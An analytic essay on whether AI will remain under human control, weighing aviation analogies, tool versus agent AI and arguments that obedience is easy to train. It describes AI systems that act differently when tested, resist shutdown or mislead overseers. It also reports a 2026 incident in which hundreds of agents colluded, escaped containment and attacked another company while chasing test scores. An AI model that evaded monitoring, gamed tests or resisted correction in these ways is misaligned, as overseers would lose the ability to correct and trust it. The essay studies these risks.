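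4. So people will keep the strategic decisions, however much of the tactical work AI does.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee holds this view, though his examples are mostly cars and drones. In replies to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he points out that Waymo's cars already make second-by-second driving decisions. He can easily imagine an army letting a drone decide when to fire at its assigned target. He finds it harder to imagine an army automating the orders it gives each drone, and harder still to imagine machines deciding how many drones to send to one part of the battlefield.

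In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a mid-2025 article in Understanding AI, Lee argues that organisations would gain little from skipping human review. An AI might one day draw a perfect blueprint for a factory in five minutes, but building the factory would still take months or years, so a few weeks of review would add little delay. People who approve big decisions are also seldom in a hurry, because a bad decision can get them fired or taken to court.

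Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects something similar in science. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares scientists and AI systems to PhD advisors and their students. Even if the systems are better researchers than people, he says, "we will still be their boss". He adds that the comparison is flawed because PhD students are supposed to become independent eventually.

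In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks noted that most aircraft have had a human pilot on board and predicted, by analogy, that people would stay involved in AI "at one level or another, for many decades". He admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them. His analogy also likens human-level AI to reaching the Moon, which no winged aircraft can do, so his remark about pilots is weak evidence about the machines that worry people most.

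One of Lee's readers objected that the factory example is misleading because speed matters so little in it, whereas nobody wants a bodyguard who must wait for approval, especially if the attacker's AI does not. Lee agrees that combat is one of the harder cases and expects armies to hand some decisions over to AI, with bad results. But he thinks bigger decisions still take longer to carry out, which leaves people time to make them. This is plausible for moving troops but less so for work done entirely in software, where an AI might carry out a plan about as fast as it can write one.

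Another difference is that a better autopilot holds its course more precisely but is no more able to plan an airline's routes, while a better language model is usually better at both writing code and advising on what to build. The boundary between tactics and strategy has been fairly stable in aviation partly because the machines that handled tactics could not handle strategy. General AI can do both, so people would have to choose to maintain the boundary.

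They might also keep it only on paper. Another reader pointed out that people defer to experts all the time, and that lawyers and journalists have already passed on AI's mistakes without checking them. Lee replied that some of those lawyers got into serious trouble and that their profession learned to check. Such correction works when mistakes come to light, as when a judge looks up an invented court case. A mediocre strategy is harder to catch, because nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. A general who approves every plan the software proposes still formally makes the strategic decisions but may have little influence over them.

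### Mixed systems outperform autonomous ones

David Mindell's examples from spaceflight, undersea exploration and aviation suggest a different argument, about performance:

1. In each of these fields, vehicles that combined people and machines were more useful than the fully autonomous ones engineers had planned.
2. The mixed systems did better because people contributed something the machines lacked.
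3. People will always have something to contribute, however capable AI becomes.
4. Organisations will choose whichever arrangement works best.
5. So the most successful AI systems will be ones that people control.

The claim that people will always have something to contribute is the hardest to defend, and Mindell's history cannot establish it because it covers only past machines. Lee argues that however intelligent an AI is, good decisions also require context and values. A chief executive may see a blueprint and realise that she forgot to ask for something important. A worker may remember that a certain part failed the last time the company used it, at a cost of $50,000. A menu may list vanilla when the customer wanted chocolate. People share much of this in conversation and never write it down where a machine could read it.

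People could lose some of their advantage in knowledge, because an AI that sat in on the meetings and talked to the customers would pick up much of the same information. The importance of people's values is more likely to last. If a cook's aim is to please a diner, the diner's opinion matters however clever the cook is.

But people can contribute to a decision without controlling it. A shop can survey its customers, and sell more because of it, without letting them run the shop. An AI could likewise ask people what they want, and do better work as a result, even if nobody could overrule it. Lee's point about context therefore supports the prediction that capable AI will keep consulting people. The prediction that people will stay in control needs another premise, such as that the law or the owners will insist on a veto.

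The performance comparison can also change, as it has in opposite directions for submersibles and combat drones. The advantage of a mixed system depends on how good the machine is alone, what the person adds and how much the connection between them hinders the work. As AI improves, the machine gets better alone, and more work is lost while it waits for a person.

### Safety comes from fixing faults one at a time

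Neither of those arguments addresses the worry that AI might not do what people tell it to. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker took up that worry in July 2026. He was criticising AI 2040, a plan that would pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the AI to study alignment, meaning how to make AI pursue what people intend. Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, says he thinks of the problem as "being like research into aviation safety". His argument, with one premise he leaves unstated, is roughly this:

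1. Aviation became safe without a grand theory of why aircraft crash. Engineers tested, monitored, built in backups, and fixed each problem they found.
2. When an AI does something its developers did not want, it has a fault of the same kind, and the techniques that make AI more capable also remove such faults.
3. Researchers cannot fix the faults of a system that does not exist yet.
4. No fault will do so much damage that people lose the chance to fix it.
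5. So developers can keep AI aligned by fixing problems as they arise, and a pause for research would achieve little.

One of Decker's examples is metal fatigue. If it brings down an aircraft, regulators make airlines inspect their engines, and that cause of crashes goes away. He says nobody is working on how to stop flying saucers from crashing, and that if someone invents them, engineers will test and fix them in the same way. Decker thinks people who wrote about AI in the 2000s made the mistake of working on the safety of a technology that did not exist yet. They foresaw that AI might do things people did not want, but they imagined an ordinary program rather than a system that learns. He also expects AIs to monitor other AIs, and compares this to a dictatorship that can read its citizens' minds.

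Decker predicts that AI will be obedient, and that is part of what worries him. He thinks that if AI destroys or enslaves humanity, it will be because people told it to.

LeCun has made a similar comparison for years. In *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview from about 2023, he mocked the idea that developers would switch on a superintelligent system and instantly lose control of it. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand people in it without a test flight. He said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but making a reliable one takes expertise, and airliners took decades to become very safe. The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during this trial and error.

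LeCun openly accepts the premise that Decker leaves unstated. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him as saying that getting AI slightly wrong might hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, "but will not wipe out humanity". His reason is that progress is gradual. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI is safer than building jets if the right safety standards are in place, and that no superhuman AI could suddenly appear, because AI advances step by step in many fields.

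The whole method depends on the premise that developers can survive AI failures and learn from them, so this is the premise critics most need to attack. Engineers could learn from each air crash because the rest of aviation survived it. Gradual progress helps because it gives developers weaker systems to learn from first, but it is enough only if those systems fail in the ways stronger ones will and someone notices the failures.

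LeCun is optimistic not only because faults can be fixed, but also because he wants to build a different kind of AI from language models, with fixed objectives that it cannot violate "by construction". According to the same collection of his remarks, he agrees with many safety researchers that current language models are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat. In Seoul he was more positive, and said that developers can adjust them not to give dangerous answers. His jet engine analogy may therefore be a better argument for the AI he proposes, which companies have yet to build, than for the language models they now sell.

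One of Decker's readers also thought he had misread AI 2040. The plan calls for slowing down once capable systems exist and then experimenting on those systems, so its researchers would not be theorising about flying saucers. Similarly, the Wright brothers spent years on the problem of control before they added an engine. They flew their gliders as kites and built a wind tunnel, because a crash in a powered machine could have killed them. They learned by trial and error, as Decker recommends, but they deliberately made many of their errors in tests where the consequences were small.

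### Faults that respond to inspection

Engineers specify what an autopilot should do in a narrow task, then test whether it does it. MCAS on the 737 MAX was a bad design, but investigators could establish exactly what it did and why, and Boeing could change its rules. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can write a complete specification for a system that may have to both draft contracts and debug programs. Jones (2026), in a Gresham College lecture, pointed out that such systems have no single standard of truth to test them against, so "we cannot tame them through verification alone". People fall back on filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring the system, and keeping a person involved in decisions.

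Being unable to fully specify an AI system does not by itself make its faults impossible to fix, only slower to fix. People already rely on medicines and employees that they cannot fully specify. A bigger difficulty is that a system that pursues a goal may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it, whereas a crack in an engine does not change when an inspector looks at it.

If the chance of failure on each flight is *p*, the chance of *n* flawless test flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is more than about 3/*n*. After 3,000 flawless tests, an engineer can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one flight in 1,000 will fail, but only if later flights are like the tests. If an AI can distinguish a test from real use, 3,000 good results limit its estimated failure rate in tests but might provide almost no evidence about its failure rate in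 real use.

Holden Karnofsky, who drew the early distinction between tools and agents, names two versions of the difficulty in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. The first is the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. Developers who train an AI to behave safely may have trouble telling whether it is safe or just good at hiding what it does. The second is the King Lear problem. An AI may truly behave well while people are in charge but differently once it has power over them, and nobody can test that in advance without giving it the power.

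Neither problem arises with an aircraft. Regulators could keep the 737 MAX on the ground for as long as they wanted. Fixing faults one at a time depends on being able to take the system out of use, and people who lose control of an AI can no longer do that.

### Would it work on a person?

Scott Alexander built his reply to Decker, *Nicholas Decker in Hell* (2026, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten), around this weakness. In the story, Decker falls into a chasm and becomes the slave of some very slow demons, who make him summarise their emails. They beat him when he makes mistakes, and harder when he tries to escape, until he stops doing either. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him and of each of a dozen or so friends, which will give about ten thousand demons some ten million human slaves. They also plan to make the humans stronger than the demons are.

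Decker asks whether the demons are worried about a revolt. One replies that beatings have worked so far and that they will beat any copies that cause new problems. Another rejects armchair theorising and says demons can learn to control strong slaves only by experimenting on them, perhaps using some to inform on the others. When Decker suggests that people who obey while they are weak might stop once they are strong, a third demon beats him for thinking this and considers the problem solved.

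Alexander asks Decker, "would this work on you?" The demons learn from the beatings how Decker behaves while they can beat him, but they plan to create slaves they cannot beat. Alexander adds that nobody knows in detail what correction does inside an AI. A child punished for stealing cookies may learn that stealing is wrong or just not to get caught, and the two can look alike from outside for a long time.

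An obvious objection is that the story assumes what it needs to prove. Decker already wants to be free when he arrives in Hell, and the demons didn't give him that wish. An AI has no life before its training, so it might have nothing to resent. LeCun told TIME that the desire to dominate comes from evolution in social species and has nothing to do with intelligence. He said that orangutans are clever and don't want to dominate anyone.

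Alexander expected critics to say he was treating AI as human, and he responded with a real case. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep isolated from one another cooperated to attack the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Alexander asked how often aircraft have this kind of problem. At least one of the models involved had received OpenAI's ordinary training for honesty and good conduct.

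The agents were trying to get high scores on a test, though, not freedom. Alexander himself says they made little effort to hide from people and never discussed moving themselves to unmonitored computers. He says his story would also require a longer-lasting task, more awareness that people might interfere, and greater ability. I think he is right to leave resentment off this list.

An agent told to make money would make less if someone switched it off, and that alone could lead it to resist, whether or not it minded taking orders.

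Alexander places AI somewhere between aircraft and people, but does not claim to know where. If he is right, a good record of correcting weak AI systems is some evidence that strong ones can be corrected too, but much weaker evidence than a similar record would be for aircraft.

### The case that engineers can handle such failures

Defenders of the aviation approach can reply that the July attack ended much as an air accident does, with published investigations. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack, and by 26 August OpenAI and two independent research organisations had published technical reports on it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Engineers now have a real failure to study, whereas before they had mostly laboratory simulations that critics called contrived.

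The conditions were also unusual. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that in many of the attacks AI companies disclosed last summer, the models were running without their regular cybersecurity guardrails, and that the public versions would almost certainly refuse to do the same. The cause looks fixable too, since some of the test questions were impossible and a company can stop rewarding its models for passing impossible tests. Alexander concedes in a footnote that this makes the incident slightly weaker evidence for his side. He also cites early research suggesting that bad habits from this kind of training do not immediately spread to other kinds of task. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, in an interview that also covered the recent incidents (Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns'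 about human extinction*).

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the incident proves that control is impossible, but the record of detection is less reassuring. Understanding AI reports that the models had been misbehaving for two months before the attack, and that OpenAI was unaware of it for most of that time. The company found and repaired some weaknesses in early July, but it missed part of what the agents had been doing, and they got out again within days. The target noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. So OpenAI had already tried fixing faults as they arose, and in this case it repaired weaknesses without asking why the agents were looking for them.

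Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, says that concentrating on securing the test environments is a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she argues that agents with the same motives will keep searching for holes, and will be much better at finding them in six months. On Planned Obsolescence, she describes the incident as a major warning shot that might be the last. The investigators had so much material to read that they relied on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Unlike the flight recorder in an air crash investigation, that agent could have deceived them. They do not believe it did, but they have no way to confirm that.

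Cotra's remedy is still partly an engineering one, since she wants developers to build models that have no motive to cheat. Decker could accept that and call it another repair. They disagree about whether developers can tell that they have removed a motive rather than taught the model to hide it. A reader of Decker traced the disagreement to how each side sees today's AI. According to this reader, both sides expect future AI to be much like today's, only smarter, but Decker thinks today's AI is already aligned and his critics think it is not.

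### What aviation can support

The history of flight is good evidence that people can automate nearly all of a task and still control its purpose. Anyone who predicts that AI will escape human control therefore needs a reason that applies to AI and not to autopilots. Critics of the analogy offer two such reasons. A general system can do strategic work as well as tactical work, and a goal-seeking system may change its behavior in response to the tests meant to check it. How much these reasons matter depends on how AI systems behave, which we cannot learn from the history of aircraft.

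Aviation owes its safety record to regulators as well as engineers. Governments investigate crashes, publish their findings and can ground a whole fleet, and they have so far refused to let airlines fly large jets with one pilot. LeCun's claim that AI is safer to develop than jets depends on having the right safety standards, and Cotra wants enforced rules for every company. The comparison with aircraft is therefore an argument for giving AI regulators similar powers, and it gives much less reason for confidence in an industry without such regulators.

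## The case for AI that plans while people act

We can learn little from the history of aviation about how engineers will build AI. Holden Karnofsky based his argument for tool AI, which he developed in 2011 and 2012, on software instead. He thought ordinary programming already produces programs that plan and leave people to act, so anyone who expects powerful AI to act for itself has to explain why it would be different.

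### Working out an action without taking it

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose well, a system has to consider several possible actions and score each one before it takes any of them.
2. Working out the best action is therefore a separate step from taking it, and programmers can keep the two apart in the code.
3. Nearly all existing software already keeps them apart.
4. Programmers can then leave out the instructions for acting and have the program display its results instead.
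5. So a display-only version of a planning AI needs less building than one that acts, and people should expect it by default.

Google Maps can score many routes without driving any of them, then show the best one on a screen. Driving that route would require a car, sensors and high confidence that the car won't hit anyone.

Karnofsky sketched the general version in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about advanced AI (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule *U*. Using a fixed body of data *D*, it predicts the outcome *f*(*a*, *D*) of each action *a* on a fixed list. It then finds the action with the highest *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), and its last line reports that action to the user. An agent could be the same program with a last line that carries out the action instead. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function *f*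 would have to do anything that people and computers couldn't do at the time. He expected engineers to build it by working out how people make predictions and running the same method on better hardware.

Fixing the data in advance also gave him an answer to the worry that a tool might do something dangerous to learn more. As he explains in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a tool that needed more data could say so and suggest how to get it. People could let it collect some kinds of data by itself once they had seen that its suggestions worked as intended. He gave a similar answer about AI that improves its own code. A tool could take part for a set number of rounds, and then the process would stop, leaving people with a better tool.

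Karnofsky admitted he was not highly confident in the first premise, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring actions before taking one. Tallinn was more worried about *f*, which he called a "rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. He also thought the argument needed too many things to be true at once. The first human-level AI would have to be a tool of this kind, its calculations would need to have no side effects, and nobody could use it to create a more dangerous kind of AI. Tallinn put the chance of all this below 10% just from the number of conditions, and probably below 1% given the other evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position, but it captured his main intuitions.

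He thought such a tool could still do harm, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the program doing so. His argument supports the prediction that people will make the decisions, but it doesn't show that those decisions will be good.

### Many limited services

Karnofsky's program is a single planner that can tackle anything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that people could get the same range of abilities from many narrower systems. He says people want AI for services such as translating a document or designing a machine. A society could have an AI service for every task, including developing new services, without any single agent that holds a long-term goal. Each service would have a job to do, limited resources, and a point at which it was finished.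 Some services might be agents, but progress would not depend on them.

Drexler uses medical research as an example. Other writers had worried that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody would have a reason to hand over cancer research as one task. It consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments and deciding which proposals to fund. Kidnapping people would not help an AI service with a narrow job like predicting how a protein folds, and the law already requires people to oversee the most sensitive jobs.

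Drexler describes engineering design as a chain of services. For a bridge, the chain might look like this:

1. An interviewing service asks the town council what it needs and writes a description, such as two lanes of traffic, a cycle path and room for ships underneath.
2. A specification service turns the description into loads, clearances and a maximum cost, and the council's engineers correct it.
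3. A design service generates candidate bridges, simulates each one under traffic, wind and flood, and stops after using a fixed amount of computing time.
4. A checking service looks for faults in the best candidates and for effects that people would probably object to.
5. A presentation service shows the council several options with their costs and risks, and the council picks one or none.
6. After builders finish the bridge, a monitoring service compares its behaviour with the simulations, and developers use the results to improve the design service.

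None of these services has the goal of getting the bridge built. The design service finishes when it returns its candidate designs, and its score does not fall if the council cancels the project. The designers also need the council, because only the people who will use the bridge can say what they want from it. Drexler therefore counts human oversight as part of the work rather than something that slows it down. People only need to set the design service's aims and check its results, not approve each candidate it simulates.

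He also explains how to remove a reason for AI advisers to manipulate people. Suppose one design would be worth 100 units to the town, and the council has a 50% chance of approving it if the description is honest and a 90% chance if it is misleading. If the presentation service is scored on the expected benefit to the town, the honest description scores 50 and the misleading one 90. If it is instead scored on the benefit *assuming the council approves the design*, both descriptions score 100, so the service gains nothing by misleading the council.

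Drexler admits that competition could bring the problem back. If AI companies succeed by selling the advice customers like best, they may end up flattering them, however carefully the scoring rule is designed. He also accepts that in a world full of capable AI services, someone could easily build a dangerous agent. He replies that people would by then have equally capable services for advice and security. This is reassuring only if they use those services before someone builds the agent.

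### Searching and explaining

Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Karnofsky in 2012, thought that a phrase like "just show the plan" left out most of the work. Karnofsky's sketch checks every possible action, which no real program could do. If a plan has 20 steps with ten choices at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. A useful planner has to find good plans while checking only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

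For hard problems this can take invention. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20. They had to understand the structure of the puzzle and invent a better method, because running ordinary human planning on a faster computer could not have produced this result. An AI that outdid human planners would similarly have to do original research and write its own programs, which would make it much less like Google Maps.

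Explaining the plan is hard too. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue chose a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures a cancer, and biologists might be unable to tell from the sequence whether the protein would work. It is also unclear how to reward good explanations. If developers reward explanations that readers like, the program may learn to flatter them. Rewarding explanations that leave readers with accurate expectations has a different problem, because the program can score well with a forecast that comes true only because people believed it.

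Karnofsky replied that software developers deal with such problems all the time. Google Maps does not represent a city as a driver would, yet its display shows the driver what to do. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in a Netflix contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and whose recommendations would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good ways of seeing why it recommended a film, though he offered this only as an intuition.

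Most of the difficulties Yudkowsky raised about tools also apply to agents. An agent has to understand the request, predict what its actions would do and search for a good plan. Yudkowsky said so, since he wanted to show that tools and agents would need the same safety specialists. The difficulty of search is therefore no reason to expect agents before tools.

Tool AI doesn't need the machinery for acting, but it does need a way to explain its plans to people, which an agent can skip. Whether this makes it easier to build depends on the job. A map is far cheaper than a driverless car. But a laboratory robot might be able to test a thousand proteins for less money than it would take to explain to a biologist why one of them should work. Tool AI is easier to build for route planning, but the claim is doubtful for some of the work people most want from advanced AI.

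Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps. Computers move data around their memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. Programs that offer suggestions seem typical because they are the ones people see. Karnofsky could answer that programmers could have made all these systems wait for approval, which is all that separability requires. But they chose not to because giving approval each time would have been a nuisance. Existing software is therefore much stronger evidence that programmers can separate planning from acting than that they will normally leave the acting to people.

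### What a summary can omit

Stuart Armstrong worried that people using tools would have to rely on an AI's summary of plans they could not follow themselves. In *Tools versus agents* he adds that designers would have to define a good summary, and that anything they forgot to include could be left out. His examples are the importance of human autonomy and the value of dealing with genuine equals. In the bridge example, the council might see each design's cost, strength and construction time but never learn that the approach road would cut a village off from its school, because nobody had told the AI to report this.

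People could not easily fix this by choosing the best of several summaries, since they would not know what each one left out. They could train the AI on small problems where they knew the right answer, but it might still summarise badly when a plan affected a whole country. Armstrong thought that spot checks would make a tool only slightly safer than an agent.

One reader replied that Armstrong was assuming an AI whose reasoning nobody could inspect. Even if people could not understand the most capable AI, they might understand a less capable one that monitored it, perhaps with several more in between. Drexler similarly proposes that AI learn from records of what people have approved and disapproved of, then use this to point out consequences they would want to know about.

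This would probably catch the problem with the village school, because people have long complained about roads like that. It would help less with a plan unlike anything people have judged before, which is the kind Armstrong had in mind. A checking service may also miss the same problems as the design service if the same developer built both and trained them on the same data.

### When the best plan is to let the tool act

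Armstrong raised a different objection in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else its owner has. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the tool becomes more capable. In practice, the recommendation might be less obvious. It could be a complicated project that gives the AI control as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the AI so often that they end up doing whatever it recommends.

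Commenters objected that a tool does nothing until someone asks, and stops once it has answered. Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that stopping is not enough, because a program can stop as instructed after suggesting a plan that makes it an agent.

He is right about that, but a suggestion has no effect until somebody accepts it. If the design service recommended that the council let it run the building site, the council could refuse. Drexler's approach would also make such a suggestion less likely, because the design service chooses among arrangements of steel and concrete, and its own future role is not one of the options. Armstrong's argument applies best to a general planner that may use all of its owner's resources. He also accepted that he had shown the effect only in a toy case and that the real question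 was how far it would generalise.

The objection is strongest when the tool's advice is correct. Letting the AI run things might be the cheapest way to get what its owner wants. If so, the tool could persuade the owner to give up the arrangement that keeps people in charge just by comparing the costs honestly.

### Dangerous results from a powerful search

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also warns about tool AI. According to SuperSummary's outline of his argument, tool AI may be less safe than it seems because a powerful search inside it can find dangerous solutions or start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

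How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* describes a small, harmless example of an unexpected solution, which Bostrom also mentions. The researchers Bird and Layzell used software that imitated evolution to arrange transistors into a circuit. They selected for circuits that produced a steady oscillating signal, expecting an oscillator. Instead the software built a radio, which used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up a faint signal from nearby machines, then amplified it.

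Drexler expects developers to remove AI components that do things unrelated to their tasks, because those activities waste resources. This would not have ruled out the radio, which did exactly what the researchers had selected for. Displaying the result before using it would not have been enough either, since Bird and Layzell had the circuit in front of them and still had to investigate how it produced its signal. Similarly, a design service could find a bridge that passes every simulation because the simulator handles wind incorrectly. A second simulator, written by other people, would be a good defence against that error, and a chain of separate services makes such a check easy to add.

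Bostrom also warns about the search process. A program working on a very hard problem may have to plan its work, and more computers or more data would often help. Tallinn had raised a similar concern with Karnofsky in 2011, asking what would stop a program from doing harm while it tried to determine, say, whether a famous conjecture was true. Karnofsky answered that predicting the result of an action is only a calculation. People can imagine jumping off a roof without doing it, and a computer can likewise evaluate a formula without interfering in the world.

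This is a good answer so long as the program can use only the hardware and data it has been given. But then the tool is safe partly because something outside it enforces those limits. Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles because he thought tools need no confinement. Bostrom's warning suggests that a tool with a sufficiently inventive search would need some confinement.

### From predicting text to taking actions

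In 2011 Tallinn warned that a powerful predictor would be unstable even if it took no actions itself. Someone could connect it to what he called a trivial "master" program, which would repeatedly query it for the best next action and carry that action out. Karnofsky replied that connecting a car to Google Maps in this way was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". When Tallinn asked whether the conversion would be rather trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". He doubted that a program that could only send data would achieve as much as a well-funded human.

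Large language models have since tested both men's expectations. Models trained to predict text and then to answer questions could draft letters, translate, and explain code before anyone connected them to software that could act. People decided what to do with the answers. This supports Karnofsky's view that AI can be very useful without acting, although whether his 2012 forecast came true overall depends on what counts as a tool.

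Turning such a model into an agent then proved both easy and tempting, because connecting a predictor to the means of acting took little extra software. The loop that runs OpenAI's Codex is close to Tallinn's master program, except that Tallinn imagined a program that would pursue a measurable goal without end, and Codex stops when the model replies to the user. Making the agents reliable was harder, and developers have used reinforcement learning to improve them.

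Language models therefore strongly support the premise that working out an action is separate from taking it, since developers can make an agent like Codex ask before it runs a command. But the same evidence undermines the conclusion that tools are the natural default, because programmers or their customers can easily put back the part that acts. Display-only AI may well come first because it takes less work to build, but adding the ability to act takes too little extra work to stop anyone from doing it. Whether people add it depends mostly on how valuable it is to them, and Gwern Branwen, among others, has argued that it is very valuable.

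The premise about listing and scoring actions has held up less well. A language model produces its answer one token at a time and does not have to compare complete plans first. A user can ask for five options with a score for each, but the scores are also generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at its recommendation. Karnofsky hoped a tool would give people a clear view of its reasoning, but a language model can serve as a tool without doing so.

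The evidence on Drexler's services is more mixed. He said agents would be one kind of product among many, and companies do sell the same model as both a chat assistant and a coding agent. But he described a world of specialised components, while a single language model can interview the council, design the bridge and criticise the design. A company can still run these as separate jobs with separate limits, so his chain remains a sensible way to organise the work, but it offers less protection if every step uses a copy of the same model. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents also cooperated in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although Drexler thought AI systems would conspire to deceive people only under peculiar and fragile conditions.

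Karnofsky changed his mind well before language models became popular. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he now took the risks of advanced AI more seriously. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. He had noticed that AI researchers who criticised Bostrom's book were not using the distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that the distinction was important. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, and thought it might make an effective agent "much easier and faster" to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large networks like those in language models, also seemed to make an AI's reasoning extremely hard to inspect. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

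This revision affects the part of the argument that language models otherwise support best. In 2011 Karnofsky pictured people writing the planning method themselves, and he cited chess programs, whose makers had mostly done so. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play better than those programs from only the rules and games against itself. A system trained by reinforcement learning gets good at choosing actions by taking them, at least in simulation. Developers can separate choosing from acting after training by making the system propose an action and wait for approval, but it remains an agent whose proposals reflect whatever its training rewarded.

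## Whether obedience is easier to build than independent goals

People who expect AI to stay under human control can accept that it will take actions itself and still argue that it will follow instructions. A coding agent that works alone all night is still a directed system if it builds what its user asked for and stops when the user says so.

Four claims support this argument: that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate; that machines have only the purposes people give them; that developers can inspect, retrain and copy an AI in ways nobody can with a person; and that following instructions is easier to teach than good values. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false, and the two about training have much more evidence than the two about where goals come from.

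### Where goals come from

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal. In his view, the goal itself comes from something other than intelligence. Like Yann LeCun, he traces people's wish to dominate to evolution, and he sees no reason for AI to share it, however intelligent it becomes.

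Many of the people Pinker criticises agree that intelligence and goals are separate, but they find this worrying because it means that intelligence doesn't give an AI good goals. They also don't need to assume that an AI would want to dominate, since almost any goal gives it some reason to avoid being switched off.

Pinker also discusses the fear that an AI would take an order too literally. Told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, it might flood a town. He thinks such stories are self-refuting. The engineers in them are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine, yet they give it control of the world without testing it. The machine can rewire brains but can't work out what a simple request meant. Pinker considers understanding what a speaker means in context to be part of intelligence.

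Language models usually understand loosely worded requests, which largely supports his view on comprehension. But a model that understands a request may still not act on it.

The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, goes further than Pinker. In an essay answering the physicist Max Tegmark, who had compared AI to a meteorite heading for Earth, the group argues that machines have no values, so people must tell them what to value and how much. It says that only living things can have preferences, and that a machine could not act against its program unless it came alive and could survive and reproduce without human help. In the group's view, an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people is out of control only in the way a speeding train can be, and the people who programmed and deployed it are to blame.

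This argument is good on responsibility but weaker on control. A runaway train has no purposes, but its passengers still can't stop it. If only living things can have purposes, machines have none by definition, but that definition doesn't help predict what a machine will do. The claim that people set the objectives also fits a guided missile better than a language model, whose training can produce aims that nobody chose.

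### Access to the network

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make a more practical argument in their essay "AI is easy to control", which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They compare training an AI with bringing up a child. Parents can't see or edit a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up fairly decent. Developers, by contrast, can read and change every number in a network, and they control everything it sees. They can also reset the network and repeat an experiment with one thing changed. And it is worth spending far more on correcting an AI than a person, because every copy can have the correction.

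Gradient descent trains a network by moving each of its numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. Pope and Belrose think this makes a secret plot unlikely, because a network plotting to kill its developers would need some of its circuitry for the plot, and gradient descent would turn that circuitry to work that reduces error.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes accepts that developers have this access but doubts that they can learn enough from it. Aircraft designers can probably explain fairly quickly why a plane tends to pitch left in thin air, but a satisfying explanation of why a language model wrote "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades of work. He also points out that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain's learning doesn't necessarily remove it. Byrnes expects the most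 powerful AI to work more like a brain than like a language model. It would keep learning as it worked, so researchers could not count on testing the same system twice.

Defenders can answer that their argument needs only a network whose numbers developers can adjust directly, which covers much more than language models. Byrnes's secret desire is also evidence about brains rather than about gradient descent. But the claim about plots has a gap too. Gradient descent removes what lowers the network's score, and a disposition to behave well until the situation changes does not lower the score during training. The circuitry behind that disposition may even raise the score, for example by helping the network predict what a grader will like. Direct access therefore makes it much easier to correct behaviour that developers can observe and score, but helps less with behaviour that has not yet appeared.

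### A target with room for error

An AI that people could safely leave in charge of everything would need almost perfect values, because a powerful system that pursued slightly wrong values as hard as it could might leave little that people care about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote about this, accepts that current training methods probably can't produce such values. He argues that developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI would not resist when people shut it down or changed its values, and it would not take over the world.

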